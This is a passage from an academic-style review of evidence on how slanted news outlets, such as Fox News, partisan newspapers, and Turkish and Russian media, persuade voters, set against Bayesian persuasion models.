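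These estimates depend on adjusting for differences between towns. Without adjustment, towns with Fox moved away from the Republicans by 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.37. The case for the adjusted figures is that similar towns with and without Fox had voted alike in 1996, and that getting Fox by 2000 did not predict changes in the vote before the channel existed. An earlier draft found no effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute the change mainly to giving larger towns more weight and removing places with unreliable data.

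Converting the vote change into a persuasion rate requires an estimate of how many people watched. According to viewing diaries, getting Fox on cable raised the share of residents who watched at least half an hour a week by 3.7 points in the district comparison. Dividing the 0.42-point vote change by 3.7 gives 11%, and corrections for non-voters and existing Republicans bring this to 11.6%. The county comparison gives 28%. Counting anyone who recalled watching in the past week makes the audience several times larger and lowers the rates to 3% and 8%. The range of 3% to 28% therefore reflects uncertainty about who was exposed as well as about votes.

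The calculation assumes that Republicans were no more likely than others to start watching when Fox arrived. In the surveys, 37.5% of people who recalled watching Fox were Republicans, compared with 26.2% of those who did not, but being Republican could have led people to watch Fox, or watching could have led them to become Republican. If Republicans were more likely to start watching, Fox must have convinced a larger share of the other new viewers than the calculation implies.

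Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found from later data that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox on cable in 2000 had it. Correcting these errors lowered the estimated effect on votes to between 0.26 and 0.36 percentage points, even though random errors of this kind normally make an effect look smaller than it is.

Even an effect this small could have decided that election. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that Fox moved about 10,800 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537. With the corrected estimates and the same assumed reach, the figure would be about 5,000 to 7,000. An outlet can therefore change the winner of a close election by convincing a small minority of its audience.

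### A channel's place in the list

By the mid-2000s nearly every cable subscriber could get Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used Fox's position in the local channel list. People browse from the channels they already watch, which tend to have low numbers, so they watch Fox more at position 25 than at position 65. Moving Fox about 15 places closer to the start of the list added about 2.5 minutes a week to average viewing.

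Those 2.5 minutes raised the Republican vote in 2008 by an estimated 0.3 points among the viewers they affected. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.6, and includes zero when the comparison covers only places in the same county. The equivalent estimate for MSNBC, a rival channel that had begun to lean left, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Cable companies might have given Fox better channel positions in conservative areas, which would produce the same pattern without any persuasion. Martin and Yurukoglu checked this using satellite subscribers in the same zip codes, who see a national channel list instead of the local one. Fox's local cable position did not predict how much Fox these subscribers watched, and it was not related to how an area had voted in 1996.

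The same paper also reports much larger effects. Martin and Yurukoglu fitted a model of viewing and voting to these results and simulated elections in which cable systems did not carry Fox. The Republican vote fell by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox's audience doubled and its coverage moved to the right, which they tracked by comparing its language with that of members of Congress. But the simulation removes all Fox viewing, which averaged around 60 minutes a week, so it extrapolates from a 2.5-minute difference to a change about 24 times as large. The 2008 estimate therefore depends heavily on how accurately the model describes regular viewers, whom channel position may hardly affect.

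Ash, Galletta, Pinna and Warshaw, in *From Viewers to Voters* (2024), applied the channel-position method to more recent elections. They found that a typical improvement in Fox's channel position raised Republican vote shares by at least half a point in presidential, Senate, House and governors' races. The earlier findings are therefore unlikely to be limited to one or two presidential contests.

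### Did voters discount the slant?

DellaVigna and Kaplan considered two ways Fox could have changed votes. Viewers unsure of its slant might have attributed some of its praise of Bush to his merits, in which case the effect should have faded as they learned about the channel. Alternatively, viewers might never have discounted its coverage enough. Towns that had Fox by 2000 moved a further 0.2 points towards the Republicans by 2004, with a standard error of 0.2. Because the effect had not faded, they leaned towards the second explanation, although growth in Fox's audience could have hidden some learning by existing viewers.

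In the basic model of persuasion, a sender can gain votes even from people who know its slant and correct for it perfectly. This gain can last, so a lasting effect on votes does not by itself show that viewers were naive.

Evidence from other newspapers fits better with the idea that readers discount slant. The surprising Denver endorsement had a larger effect than the predictable one in New York, as it should if readers consider how likely the paper was to endorse the candidate anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow caution that the confidence intervals for predictable endorsements are wide. They also describe Gentzkow and Shapiro's study of American newspapers from 1868 to 1928, when many papers openly declared their party. The first paper in a county raised turnout by about one percentage point, but partisan papers had no significant effect on the parties' vote shares. The basic model also predicts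 no effect on vote shares from papers that always praise their party's candidates.

*Does the Media Matter?* (Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, 2009) reports a field experiment in Virginia whose result simple persuasion would not predict. In 2005, the researchers recruited 3,347 households that said they took neither of Washington's two main newspapers. About a month before the election for governor, they randomly assigned each household to receive a free ten-week subscription to the liberal *Washington Post*, one to the conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. They interviewed 1,081 participants after the election.

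Among participants who said they had voted, the *Post* raised support for the Democrat by 11.2 percentage points and the *Times* raised it by 7.4, each with a standard error of 4.5. The 95% intervals are roughly 2 to 20 points for the *Post* and −1 to 16 for the *Times*. The conservative *Times* seems to have helped the Democrat, or at least not to have helped the Republican much.

Bernhardt and colleagues discussed the working version of the experiment as evidence that voters allow for slant. The autumn of 2005 was bad for Republicans, and both newspapers covered the war in Iraq and a failed Supreme Court nomination. A reader who knows that a newspaper favours Republicans should take its bad news about them seriously, and should also draw conclusions if it reports little good news.

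Gerber and colleagues also offer simpler explanations. The facts reported by both papers may have mattered more than their differences in slant, and the Democratic candidate was fairly conservative, so the *Times* was not strongly against him. The experiment was also too small to distinguish the papers' effects reliably. Those effects differed by 3.8 points, but statistical significance required a difference of about 8.6. The papers had no detectable effect on participants' knowledge of recent news or their opinions on national issues, so the experiment gives no direct evidence of the change in beliefs that the Bayesian explanation requires.

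### Did moderates or partisans switch?

The basic model predicts that a favourable message changes only the votes of doubters near the threshold. Testing this requires knowing each voter's position before the message arrived, which election returns do not show.

DellaVigna and Kaplan sorted congressional districts into thirds by their Republican vote. The effect of Fox was smaller in Republican districts than in Democratic ones, by 0.28 points (standard error 0.27) in one comparison and 0.64 points (standard error 0.24) in the other. They suggest that Republican districts had fewer people left to convince. For example, if non-Republicans made up 40% of voters instead of 60%, and Fox convinced the same fraction of them, its effect would be a third smaller. Given an average effect of 0.69 points, a gap of 0.64 is larger than this would imply, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out their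 explanation.

The effect was no larger in the middle third of districts than in the Democratic third. This comparison cannot settle whether voters near the threshold switch, as predicted, because an evenly divided district need not contain many undecided voters. If half its voters have a prior of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, a message with a slant of 1/2 changes no votes there. The same message could win over every doubter in a heavily Democratic district where the doubters all have priors of 0.4.

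Some of the gain may have come from higher turnout rather than from voters switching parties. In the county comparison, Fox raised the number of votes cast by 1.8%, and in the district comparison the increase was concentrated in Democratic districts. DellaVigna and Kaplan infer that Fox mobilised conservatives there who would otherwise have stayed at home. These people may have been firm supporters of the party who were undecided only about whether to vote, a choice the basic model leaves out because it assumes everyone votes. Fox also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, mostly in races it barely covered. This is hard to explain as the effect of news about a particular candidate's quality, but easier if people who turned out for Bush also voted for other Republicans. Turnout effects are less certain than effects on vote shares, and Martin and Yurukoglu could not estimate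 a turnout effect precisely.

Mobilisation matters most in an electorate with two camps and no middle. A sender there may be unable to change anyone's mind but can still win by bringing more of its own camp to the polls. A slanted outlet could therefore have a large effect on the result even if its persuasion rate among opponents is zero.

Martin and Yurukoglu use a fitted model to estimate how much watching three extra minutes of Fox News a week raises the probability of voting Republican. The table gives the effect for different kinds of viewer, in percentage points.

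| Viewer's initial position | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Democrat | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Centrist | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Median Republican | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Republicans change least, as the threshold prediction implies, but Democrats change at least as much as centrists, which it does not imply. Much of this pattern comes from the form of Martin and Yurukoglu's model, which does not estimate a separate effect for each group. It assumes that viewers move a fixed fraction of the distance towards the channel's position (just over 5% for an hour a week over a year), so those who start furthest away move furthest. In the basic model, the same message moves everyone's log odds equally.

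Their data also contain weak evidence in the other direction. When a channel's position in the list leads people to watch it, the effect on their votes is larger than the simple association between viewing and voting. They suggest that people who choose channels this way probably have weak political attachments and are therefore easier to persuade. This fits the threshold prediction, but errors in measuring how much people watch would also weaken the simple association.

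The Virginia experiment could provide little evidence about the difference between partisans and moderates. Only 718 participants reported both that they voted and which candidate they chose, and dividing them into groups would have made the standard errors even larger.

### Tastes, feedback and polarisation

The models in which outlets compete for an audience assume that people prefer news that suits their politics. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that they do, though moderately. A viewer whose politics matched Fox's in 2008 was about 45% more likely to watch Fox than MSNBC. Audiences were still mixed, and in their simulation about a quarter of Fox's 2008 viewers voted Democratic. A channel that attracted only people who agreed with it would have had few votes to change.

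The taste for like-minded news can combine with persuasion. A person who watches a slanted channel moves towards its views, then likes the channel better and watches more. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated 10,000 viewers over ten years with the channels' 2008 slants. The distribution of opinions began with a single peak and developed separate peaks on the left and right. An index of polarisation, which rises when people form like-minded groups whose views are far apart, rose by about 2.5%, from 0.279 to 0.286. When they removed the taste for like-minded news, the distribution kept roughly one peak and shifted to the right as more people on the left watched Fox.

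They compare this with survey answers from 1996 to 2014, in which the same index rose by about 0.004 a decade. They conclude in one passage that cable news can account for all of the increase, and in another that it accounts for about two-thirds. A larger problem is the uncertainty of the survey trend, which has a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.009. The simulation shows that cable news could have caused a small increase of this size, but not that it did, and it leaves most of the much faster polarisation in Congress unexplained.

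The feedback also complicates any test of how polarisation affects slant. The cable channels moved further apart between 2000 and 2012. If the public also became more divided over that period, the pattern would fit the prediction of Bernhardt and colleagues that a polarised audience makes slant profitable, but it would be equally consistent with the channels having divided the public.

### Do divided societies get less slanted news?

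None of the studies above tests Molavi and Gitmez's theorem on dispersion and manipulation, because none compares the slants a persuader chooses for electorates with different amounts of disagreement.

Martin and Yurukoglu provide evidence on whether a channel's slant is the one its audience would prefer. In their simulations, a much more centrist position would have increased Fox's average weekly viewing by about 5 minutes in 2000 and 35 minutes in 2008. Fox's actual position was close to the one that would win the most votes for Republicans, and by 2008 was slightly beyond it. Moving further right would have driven away the liberal viewers it could still influence.

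That looks more like a persuader than a business selling viewers the news they like, but the calculation holds the other channels' positions fixed. Ratings also differ from profits. Fox received 64% of its revenue in 2015 from fees that cable companies pay to carry it, and these companies may pay more for a distinctive channel. Viewers in this model take what they hear at face value, so the result doesn't support the credibility mechanism either. A more extreme channel loses influence because fewer people watch, rather than because fewer people are convinced, as happens to a more slanted sender in Molavi and Gitmez's model.

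The cross-country evidence is even less direct. In *Inequality and Media Capture* (2008), which Molavi and Gitmez cite, Maria Petrova finds that countries with greater inequality tend to have less free media. If inequality measured the dispersion of opinion, this association would be evidence against the theorem.

But inequality is a poor measure of disagreement about a government. Rich and poor citizens may agree that a leader is incompetent, while a country with equal incomes may be divided over religion or language. Inequality can also affect the media without changing the spread of opinion. It gives wealthy people more reason to fear redistribution and more money to influence what newspapers report, which is the mechanism Petrova proposes. A captured press may in turn help keep a country unequal, so causation could run in either direction.

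Inequality may also change the typical voter's opinion of the government, and therefore how much slant she tolerates, which could hide an effect of dispersion. Media freedom also differs from low slant, since an index of freedom may reflect censorship laws or attacks on journalists, whereas the theorem is about how often reports are false.

A better test would start by surveying how competent people think the government is and how sure they need to be before they support it. Researchers could then compare societies whose answers have similar medians but different spreads, treating single-peaked and single-dipped societies separately. They would also need an independent record of events, such as revised economic statistics, to count how often state media had reported bad results as good ones.

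This would take a lot of data. In the earlier table of symmetric electorates, a government facing a tight peak of opinion chose a slant of 0.36 and one facing a broad peak chose 0.22. Even if the observed frequencies matched these figures exactly, researchers would need about 80 bad results from each country for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If statistics came out monthly and half were bad, that would take more than 13 years, and neither public opinion nor the government's editorial policy could change much in that time.

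## Do partisans read slanted news the way the models assume?

We can learn little from election results about how individual readers treat a slanted source. The basic model assumes that readers discount the slant and that they all draw the same inference from the same message, whatever they believed beforehand. Models of competing outlets also make differing assumptions about how people choose what to read. Some assume that readers prefer news they agree with, while others assume that they pick the outlet whose errors will harm them least. Researchers can examine these assumptions separately through surveys and experiments on individual readers.

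### Predictable and surprising endorsements

Newspaper endorsements are well suited to testing whether readers discount slanted messages, because an endorsement is a public message with only two possible values, from a source whose politics readers can learn. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, assume that a newspaper knows more than its readers about the candidates' quality and endorses the Democrat if its information is favourable enough. A left-leaning newspaper endorses Democrats on weaker evidence, so readers learn less when it endorses a Democrat than when it endorses a Republican.

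If readers allow for this, the two possible endorsements must balance, because a reader's posteriors average to her prior:

chance of endorsing the Democrat × effect of doing so = chance of endorsing the Republican × effect of doing so

Knight and Chiang estimate that *The New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000. If its readers correctly allowed for that leaning, an endorsement of George W. Bush would have moved them nine times as far as its actual endorsement of Al Gore did. At *The Washington Post*, which had a 54% chance of endorsing the Democrat, the two endorsements would have had nearly equal effects.

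The data come from a survey that polled hundreds of Americans each day in the run-up to the 2000 and 2004 elections and recorded which newspaper each person read most often. Of the 32,014 people in the sample, 12% answered after their paper had published its endorsement, so Knight and Chiang could compare readers of the same paper before and after. Papers that endorsed Bush show a contrast similar to the one between *The Denver Post* and *The New York Times*. The predictable endorsement by *The Dallas Morning News* won over fewer than 1% of readers, while the surprising one by the *Chicago Sun-Times* won over about 3%. In a regression that included both whether a paper had made an endorsement and how credible that endorsement was, credibility predicted the change in votes, and the presence of an endorsement added nothing detectable. If readers had taken endorsements at face value, the presence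 of an endorsement would have predicted the change and credibility would have added nothing.

This pattern could also arise from how Knight and Chiang measured a paper's leaning. They inferred it partly from its readers' politics, so a surprising endorsement tends to reach people who mostly prefer the other candidate, which leaves more of them to win over. To check this, they repeated the analysis with only self-described moderates, and the effect of credibility became stronger. In the published version, Chiang and Knight (2011) add that endorsements moved moderates more than others, as the basic model predicts for voters near the threshold.

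The result is significant only at the 10% level when each newspaper's readers are allowed their own trend over the campaign, and it is not significant for 2000 alone. A surprising endorsement is also a news story, so more readers may hear about it. Some of its extra effect could come from this attention rather than from reasoning about slant.

Endorsements are also an easy case because they appear openly every four years. A regular reader may remember the last few, but she has no such record of the stories her paper chose not to print.

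### Do readers know which way an outlet leans?

Readers can discount only the slant they perceive. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) asked Turkish participants to rate the pro-government slant of four online outlets on a five-point scale. *Sabah* scored 3.45 and *Hürriyet* 3.18, while the opposition outlets *Medyascope* and *Gazete Duvar* scored 2.78 and 2.77. Government supporters and opponents agreed that *Sabah* was the most pro-government outlet and *Hürriyet* the second most.

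Participants seem to have underestimated the differences between the outlets, though. Turkish students who coded 744 articles from the four outlets judged that the choice of topic favoured the government in 92% of articles from *Sabah* and 79% from *Hürriyet*, but in only 5% from *Medyascope* and 8% from *Gazete Duvar*. Many participants had never heard of the two smaller outlets, which may account for some of the gap between their ratings and the students' coding.

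American partisans may make the opposite mistake about the other side's outlets. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala linked survey answers to web browsing records and found that people held hostile views of news sources they rarely visited. They argue that partisans judge these outlets by inaccurate, negative stereotypes, and that contact with an outlet can improve its reputation.

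Such mistakes change how persuasive an outlet is. Suppose an outlet praises a bad A half the time, but a voter with a prior of 0.4 thinks it does so 90% of the time. Its praise raises her belief to 43% instead of 57%, so she still votes for B. A sender gains nothing from reducing its slant if sceptics don't notice. Molavi and Gitmez's conclusion that a more varied public gets more truthful news in a single-peaked society therefore relies on sceptics knowing how an outlet slants its news, even though they may never read it.

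### Why log odds make a sharper test

In the basic model, a public message shifts the log odds of any two readers who know the rule in the same direction and by the same amount.

Changes in percentage points are a poor substitute for changes in odds when measuring how much weight readers give a message. Suppose a message raises one group's belief in A from 50% to 55% and another's from 90% to 95%. The first group's odds were multiplied by 1.2 and the second's by 2.1, so the second group treated the message as much stronger evidence. Had it given the message the same weight as the first group, its belief would have risen to just below 92%. Partisan reading can therefore go unnoticed when groups gain the same number of points, and readers who all follow Bayes' rule with the same likelihood ratio can still gain different amounts.

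A test that checks only which way readers' views move would also miss mild partisanship. Suppose A's supporters think praise is twice as likely when A is good as when A is bad, while opponents think it is only 1.2 times as likely. Praise makes both groups more favourable to A, but supporters infer more from it.

To run the test in log odds, a researcher has to ask each person for a probability, because group averages can mislead. If half a group starts at 10% and half at 70%, its average is 40%. A message that doubles everyone's odds raises the average to about 50%, and someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the odds had risen by half. Vote shares are even harder to interpret because they depend on how many people are near the threshold, and answers on a five-point approval scale can't be converted to odds. The experiments below mostly measured opinions or votes, so they are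 better evidence of which way people moved than of whether they gave the message equal weight.

### Arguments that move both sides

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2021) brings together 23 survey experiments in which researchers showed randomly chosen people information or arguments about a policy and compared their opinions with those of people who had seen something else or nothing. The subjects include the minimum wage, gun control, immigration and free trade. Supporters and opponents of a policy both moved a little in the direction of the argument, and by about the same amount. For example, an argument for immigration makes both supporters and opponents of immigration slightly more favourable to it, and leaves the two groups about as far apart as before.

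These shifts are small, but in a dissertation based on 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016) found that most lasted at least 10 days. That makes it less likely that participants were only saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear.

Coppock's results conflict with a famous experiment from 1979. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave mixed evidence on capital punishment to its supporters and opponents, and reported that both groups became more extreme. Guess and Coppock (2020) redesigned the experiment, and Coppock analyses both 682 online participants' own assessments of how their views had changed and direct measures of those views. The choice of measure matters because people asked whether the evidence changed their minds may use their answer to restate which side they are on. Coppock concludes that the evidence for backlash comes from weak research designs and that stronger designs reverse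 the finding.

Coppock's claim is about persuasive information, not *group cues*, which tell people where their party or group stands. Coppock suspects that such cues are one of the main reasons the camps disagree so much to begin with. A report in a partisan outlet often contains both, since the outlet's name is itself a cue. The experiments therefore support the models' assumption best when readers have no strong opinion of the source, and are much weaker evidence of how a government's opponents interpret reports from a state broadcaster.

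### A campaign that divided neighbourhoods

In April 2017 Turks voted on constitutional changes that would increase the president's power. Baysan helped to design a door-to-door campaign against the changes as an experiment, reported in *Persistent Polarizing Effects of Persuasion* (2022). Baysan randomly assigned 100 of 550 neighbourhoods in the province of Izmir to the campaign, and volunteers from the main opposition party visited them before the vote. In 48 of these neighbourhoods the volunteers talked about the worsening economy and security under President Erdoğan, and in 52 they explained how the changes would weaken checks on any president.

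The campaign had no effect on average, but it raised the "No" vote in some neighbourhoods and lowered it in others. The table groups neighbourhoods by how well the main opposition party had done there in 2015.

| Opposition support in 2015 | Effect on "No" vote (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.6 | 0.76 |
| Second quarter | −3.4 | 0.001 |
| Third quarter | +1.2 | 0.03 |
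| Highest quarter | +0.8 | 0.03 |

The two versions of the campaign had similar effects. Turnout hardly changed in 2017, and the pattern was almost as strong in the 2018 elections, though less clear in 2019.

The loss in the second quarter is the firmest of these results. When Baysan compared the estimates with what random reassignments of the campaign would produce by chance, the p-value in the second quarter was still about 0.005, while those in the third and highest quarters rose to between about 0.06 and 0.11. Oddly, the backlash was clearest in the second quarter and not where the government was strongest. Izmir is an opposition stronghold, and Baysan gives the 3.4-point loss as 5.3% of the "No" vote. This implies that about 64% of voters in those neighbourhoods would have voted "No" without the campaign, so the canvassers lost votes in places where most people already agreed with them.

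Baysan's preferred explanation is that the campaign made voters think about presidential power, which led some to switch sides. Some voters who favoured a strong president had supported the opposition for other reasons, such as religion or social identity, and they switched. In opposition areas, the voters who switched were those who disliked concentrated power but had been backing the government. If this is right, the campaign changed which issue people voted on but not necessarily their beliefs about it, and nobody had to misread evidence.

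Disagreement about a second fact could also have divided them, as in the models of belief divergence. In a national survey before the referendum, most people in both camps said that the fall of the Turkish lira had hurt them. Most opposition supporters blamed the government, while most government supporters blamed outside threats. Bad economic news gives someone who blames foreign enemies a reason to want a stronger president. This explanation fits the campaign about the government's record better than the one about checks and balances, which had much the same effect without mentioning that record. Distrust of the opposition's volunteers could explain both results, and threats kept them from canvassing 20 of the 100 neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood-level election returns can't distinguish between these explanations.

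### Independent television in Russia

Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy*, found a similar division before Russia's parliamentary election of September 2016. TV Rain was then the country's only independent television channel with news coverage, and viewers could get most of its programmes only through a paid website. In 15 randomly chosen cities out of 42, the researchers arranged a free month's trial and advertised it on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. (Five other cities got the trial without the advertising, and it had no effect there.)

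On average, the advertised trial did not significantly change the vote for the ruling party, United Russia. The estimates imply that the party lost about 5 votes per 100 registered voters in districts where 10% of them had voted for it in 2011, and gained about 8 where 25% had.

Those are very large effects for a small change in viewing. The campaign raised views of the channel's web pages by 11%, in cities where about 1.1% of the population visited the site each day. If visitors rose in proportion, the extra audience was about 0.1% of the population a day, or at most about 2% over the 18 days before the election, if every extra visitor was a different person. Watching TV Rain cannot explain an eight-point change. Enikolopov and colleagues point out that the advertisements themselves may have had an effect. The advertisements appeared about 1.5 million times per city and attracted comments,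 some hostile. With only 15 fully treated cities, chance differences between cities could also have enlarged the estimates.

In a second experiment, interviewers asked 1,211 people in 12 other cities how they planned to vote and gave two-thirds of them a code for a free month of TV Rain. After the election, they reinterviewed 483 of the 1,211. Among people who got news from social media, the offer raised reported voting for United Russia by about 33 percentage points in those who had planned to vote for it, and had no clear effect on the others. Among people who relied on traditional media, the offer lowered reported voting for United Russia by about 25 points, regardless of how they had planned to vote.

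People who intended to vote the same way thus reacted in opposite ways to being offered the same channel, depending on where else they got their news. This is hard to explain if partisans simply distort any news they dislike. Enikolopov and colleagues suggest that social media gave government supporters rebuttals and like-minded people to discuss them with, or that seeing how active the opposition was alarmed supporters into voting. In that case, the mobilised supporters need not have come to think better of the government.

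The true effect on votes is probably smaller than the estimate. The offer led only about 14% of those who received it to start watching, which is fewer than the 25% of traditional-media users who apparently changed their vote. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so they may not conflict.

### Seven months of the other side's news

The ratings of Turkish outlets came from a much longer experiment. Between 2021 and 2022, Bowles and colleagues assigned government supporters to an opposition outlet and opponents to a pro-government one, with a control group. The analysis covers 3,851 people recruited through Facebook advertisements, with an average age of about 29. For seven months, participants followed their assigned outlet on social media, received its main headlines weekly through an app, and could win rewards in monthly quizzes about its articles.

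Government supporters and opponents both moved towards the side favoured by the news they read, but the two groups responded differently. Opposition outlets lowered intentions to vote for the ruling AKP by 6 percentage points, and pro-government outlets raised them by 5. Government supporters who read opposition news liked the opposition parties more, but became unsure how to vote rather than planning to vote for them. Opponents who read pro-government news became 6 points less likely to plan to vote for the opposition and thought better of the government's performance. Their warmer view of the ruling party was still detectable more than a year later.

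This is good evidence against a general backlash, but it does not show that the two camps draw the same inference from the same news, because most participants received only the other side's news. The main results therefore compare camps reading different outlets. A small group did receive its own side's news, and from its results Bowles and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two effects comes from the outlets, not the kinds of people who read them.

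Strong partisans were less willing than weak ones to read the assigned outlet, and their opinions changed somewhat less. The effects on the two groups looked similar after adjusting for how much they read, although Bowles and colleagues call this analysis only suggestive. This result is consistent with strong partisans responding normally to the news they read, but reading less of the news that would change their minds. If so, polarisation would limit persuasion more by shrinking the audience than by changing how people reason.

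The movement towards the other camp had a drawback. Among weaker partisans, pro-government news reduced support for democratic principles by 0.15 standard deviations.

### Setting, outcome and repetition

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What people received | What researchers measured | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock | An argument about a policy | Opinions on the policy | Both camps towards the argument |
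| Baysan | A visit from opposition volunteers | Votes by neighbourhood | Apart |
| Enikolopov and colleagues, cities | Advertisements and a free trial of TV Rain | Votes by polling station | Apart |
| Enikolopov and colleagues, individuals | A free month of TV Rain | Reported votes | Supporters towards the government if they used social media for news; both camps away from it otherwise |
| Bowles and colleagues | Seven months of the other side's news | Opinions and voting intentions | Each camp towards its assigned outlet |

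Authoritarian politics can't be the whole explanation, since Baysan's study and the one by Bowles and colleagues took place in the same country under the same leader. But the circumstances were very different. Baysan's volunteers went door to door during a state of emergency, months after an attempted coup. They announced their party and asked for a vote on a single question. Someone reading headlines on a phone has no canvasser to argue with and no immediate choice to make.

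Votes can also divide even when everyone's beliefs move in the same direction. Suppose a town has 1,000 supporters of the ruling party and half of them usually vote, giving it 500 votes. Critical news lowers everyone's opinion of the party, and 50 supporters abandon it. If the news also makes the remaining 950 worry about losing, and 60% of them vote, the party gets 570 votes. Opinions all moved in the same direction, as the basic model requires, but the party gained votes. This may partly explain the result in Russia, where turnout rose along with the vote for United Russia in its stronger districts. It is a less likely explanation for Izmir, because turnout there hardly changed.

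A news outlet's effect also depends on what people would have watched instead. Rahmani (2026), who ran an experiment on independent but self-censoring news in Dar es Salaam, explains that such an outlet might lower support for the regime among people who would otherwise have relied on state media. It could also raise support among opponents, by replacing harsher sources or by describing the regime more favourably than they expected. The two camps would then move towards each other even if they read the news in the same way.

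Repeated exposure seems to change the result too. When Bowles and colleagues surveyed their participants after four months, those reading pro-government news had become somewhat more negative about the AKP, but by seven months this had reversed. Hostility between the camps had fallen at four months and returned by seven, so an experiment that stopped at four months would have missed both reversals.

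Most earlier experiments were shorter. Bowles and colleagues describe one, by Bail and colleagues, in which a month of opposing messages from an automated Twitter account made Republicans more polarised and had no effect on Democrats. In another, by Levy, two months of following opposing outlets on Facebook reduced hostility but did not change political opinions. Cruz, Larreguy and Tiburcio (2025), in *Political Polarisation*, review this research and conclude that sustained, voluntary exposure works better than one-off or forced exposure. Larreguy also co-authored the Turkish study, so the review does not independently confirm it. The effects of Baysan's campaign lasted well beyond a single visit, so an initial backlash does not always fade by itself.

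Readers could get better at allowing for an outlet's slant over time, because they learn about the outlet as well as the news. In the Turkish experiment, both camps came to trust the other side's outlets more. In the model where readers don't know the size of an outlet's shift, years of reading would not reveal it. But real readers can check some reports, such as those on prices, against their own experience, which the model leaves out.

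### Accuracy or comfort?

People on opposite sides clearly prefer different outlets, but this does not show why. In the model of Alonso and Padró i Miquel, even readers who only want to vote correctly tend to choose an outlet on their own side.

Trust and reading habits at the start of the Turkish experiment suggest that people read news for more than one reason. The strongest supporters and opponents of the government differed by about one standard deviation in how much they trusted pro-government outlets, but by only half a standard deviation in how much they read them. Opponents were reading outlets they distrusted. These outlets made up most of the country's media, so they may have been hard to avoid, and a careful reader can also learn from a source she distrusts.

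Bowles and colleagues found higher consumption of the assigned outlets at least a year later, even though the rewards had ended. People who avoided the other side's news only because they disliked it should have stopped reading once they were no longer rewarded. The result fits Peterson and Kagalwala's view that people avoid some outlets because they misjudge them. But participants had followed the outlets on social media, and a feed that kept showing the outlets' headlines could produce the same result without any lasting change in taste.

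The two kinds of outlet also appealed to readers in different ways. Participants who read opposition outlets became more familiar with them and came to see pro-government reporting as more biased, which suggests that accuracy mattered to them. Those who read pro-government outlets came to find them more informative, more varied and more entertaining. Entertainment is a separate motive from accuracy and political comfort, and resembles the listener's enjoyment of "everything else on the programme" in the model of Bernhardt and colleagues. It gives a well-funded outlet a way to reach people who reject its politics.

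The articles themselves support this. Bowles and colleagues used a language model to classify nearly 149,000 of them. In the pro-government outlets, 24% to 29% of articles covered the eight most contentious issues, compared with 42% to 45% in the opposition outlets. Pro-government outlets also published a larger share of articles that leaned against their own side. This mixture resembles what Alonso and Padró i Miquel expect from a captured outlet that wants readers to believe it. Because a reader can open the articles she agrees with and skip the rest, her choice of outlet is only a rough guide to the slant she sees.

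In Russia, some viewers seem to have been more curious about opposing news than put off by it. Among people who got news from social media, Enikolopov and colleagues found that the free code raised first-time viewing of TV Rain by about 38 percentage points in those who planned to vote for United Russia and by 9 points in everyone else. If viewers preferred agreeable news, the code should have had a smaller effect on the first group. Perhaps the government's critics already knew what the channel offered, or government supporters watched in order to argue with it.

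Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. According to a summary by Bowles and colleagues, the viewers' opinions became more moderate on the topics they had seen covered, but the effects faded after two months and did not extend to their broader attitudes or their feelings about the other party. The experiment shows that committed viewers can learn from an opposing channel, as the basic model assumes. It can't show why they had chosen Fox, and because they were paid, watching CNN was not entirely their own choice. The effects could have faded either because the viewers forgot what they had seen or because other news replaced it.

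A cleaner test would vary what people gain from being right. If they choose outlets for accuracy, a reward for correct answers should change what they read, but if they choose for comfort, they have no reason to switch until the reward outweighs that comfort. The reward might have to be large. In the earlier example of a sceptic who gives A a 35% chance of being good, the better outlet raised her chance of choosing correctly from 65% to 68%. If the right answer earned her $10, that outlet would be worth 30 cents to her, so even a slight preference for agreeable news could decide what she reads.
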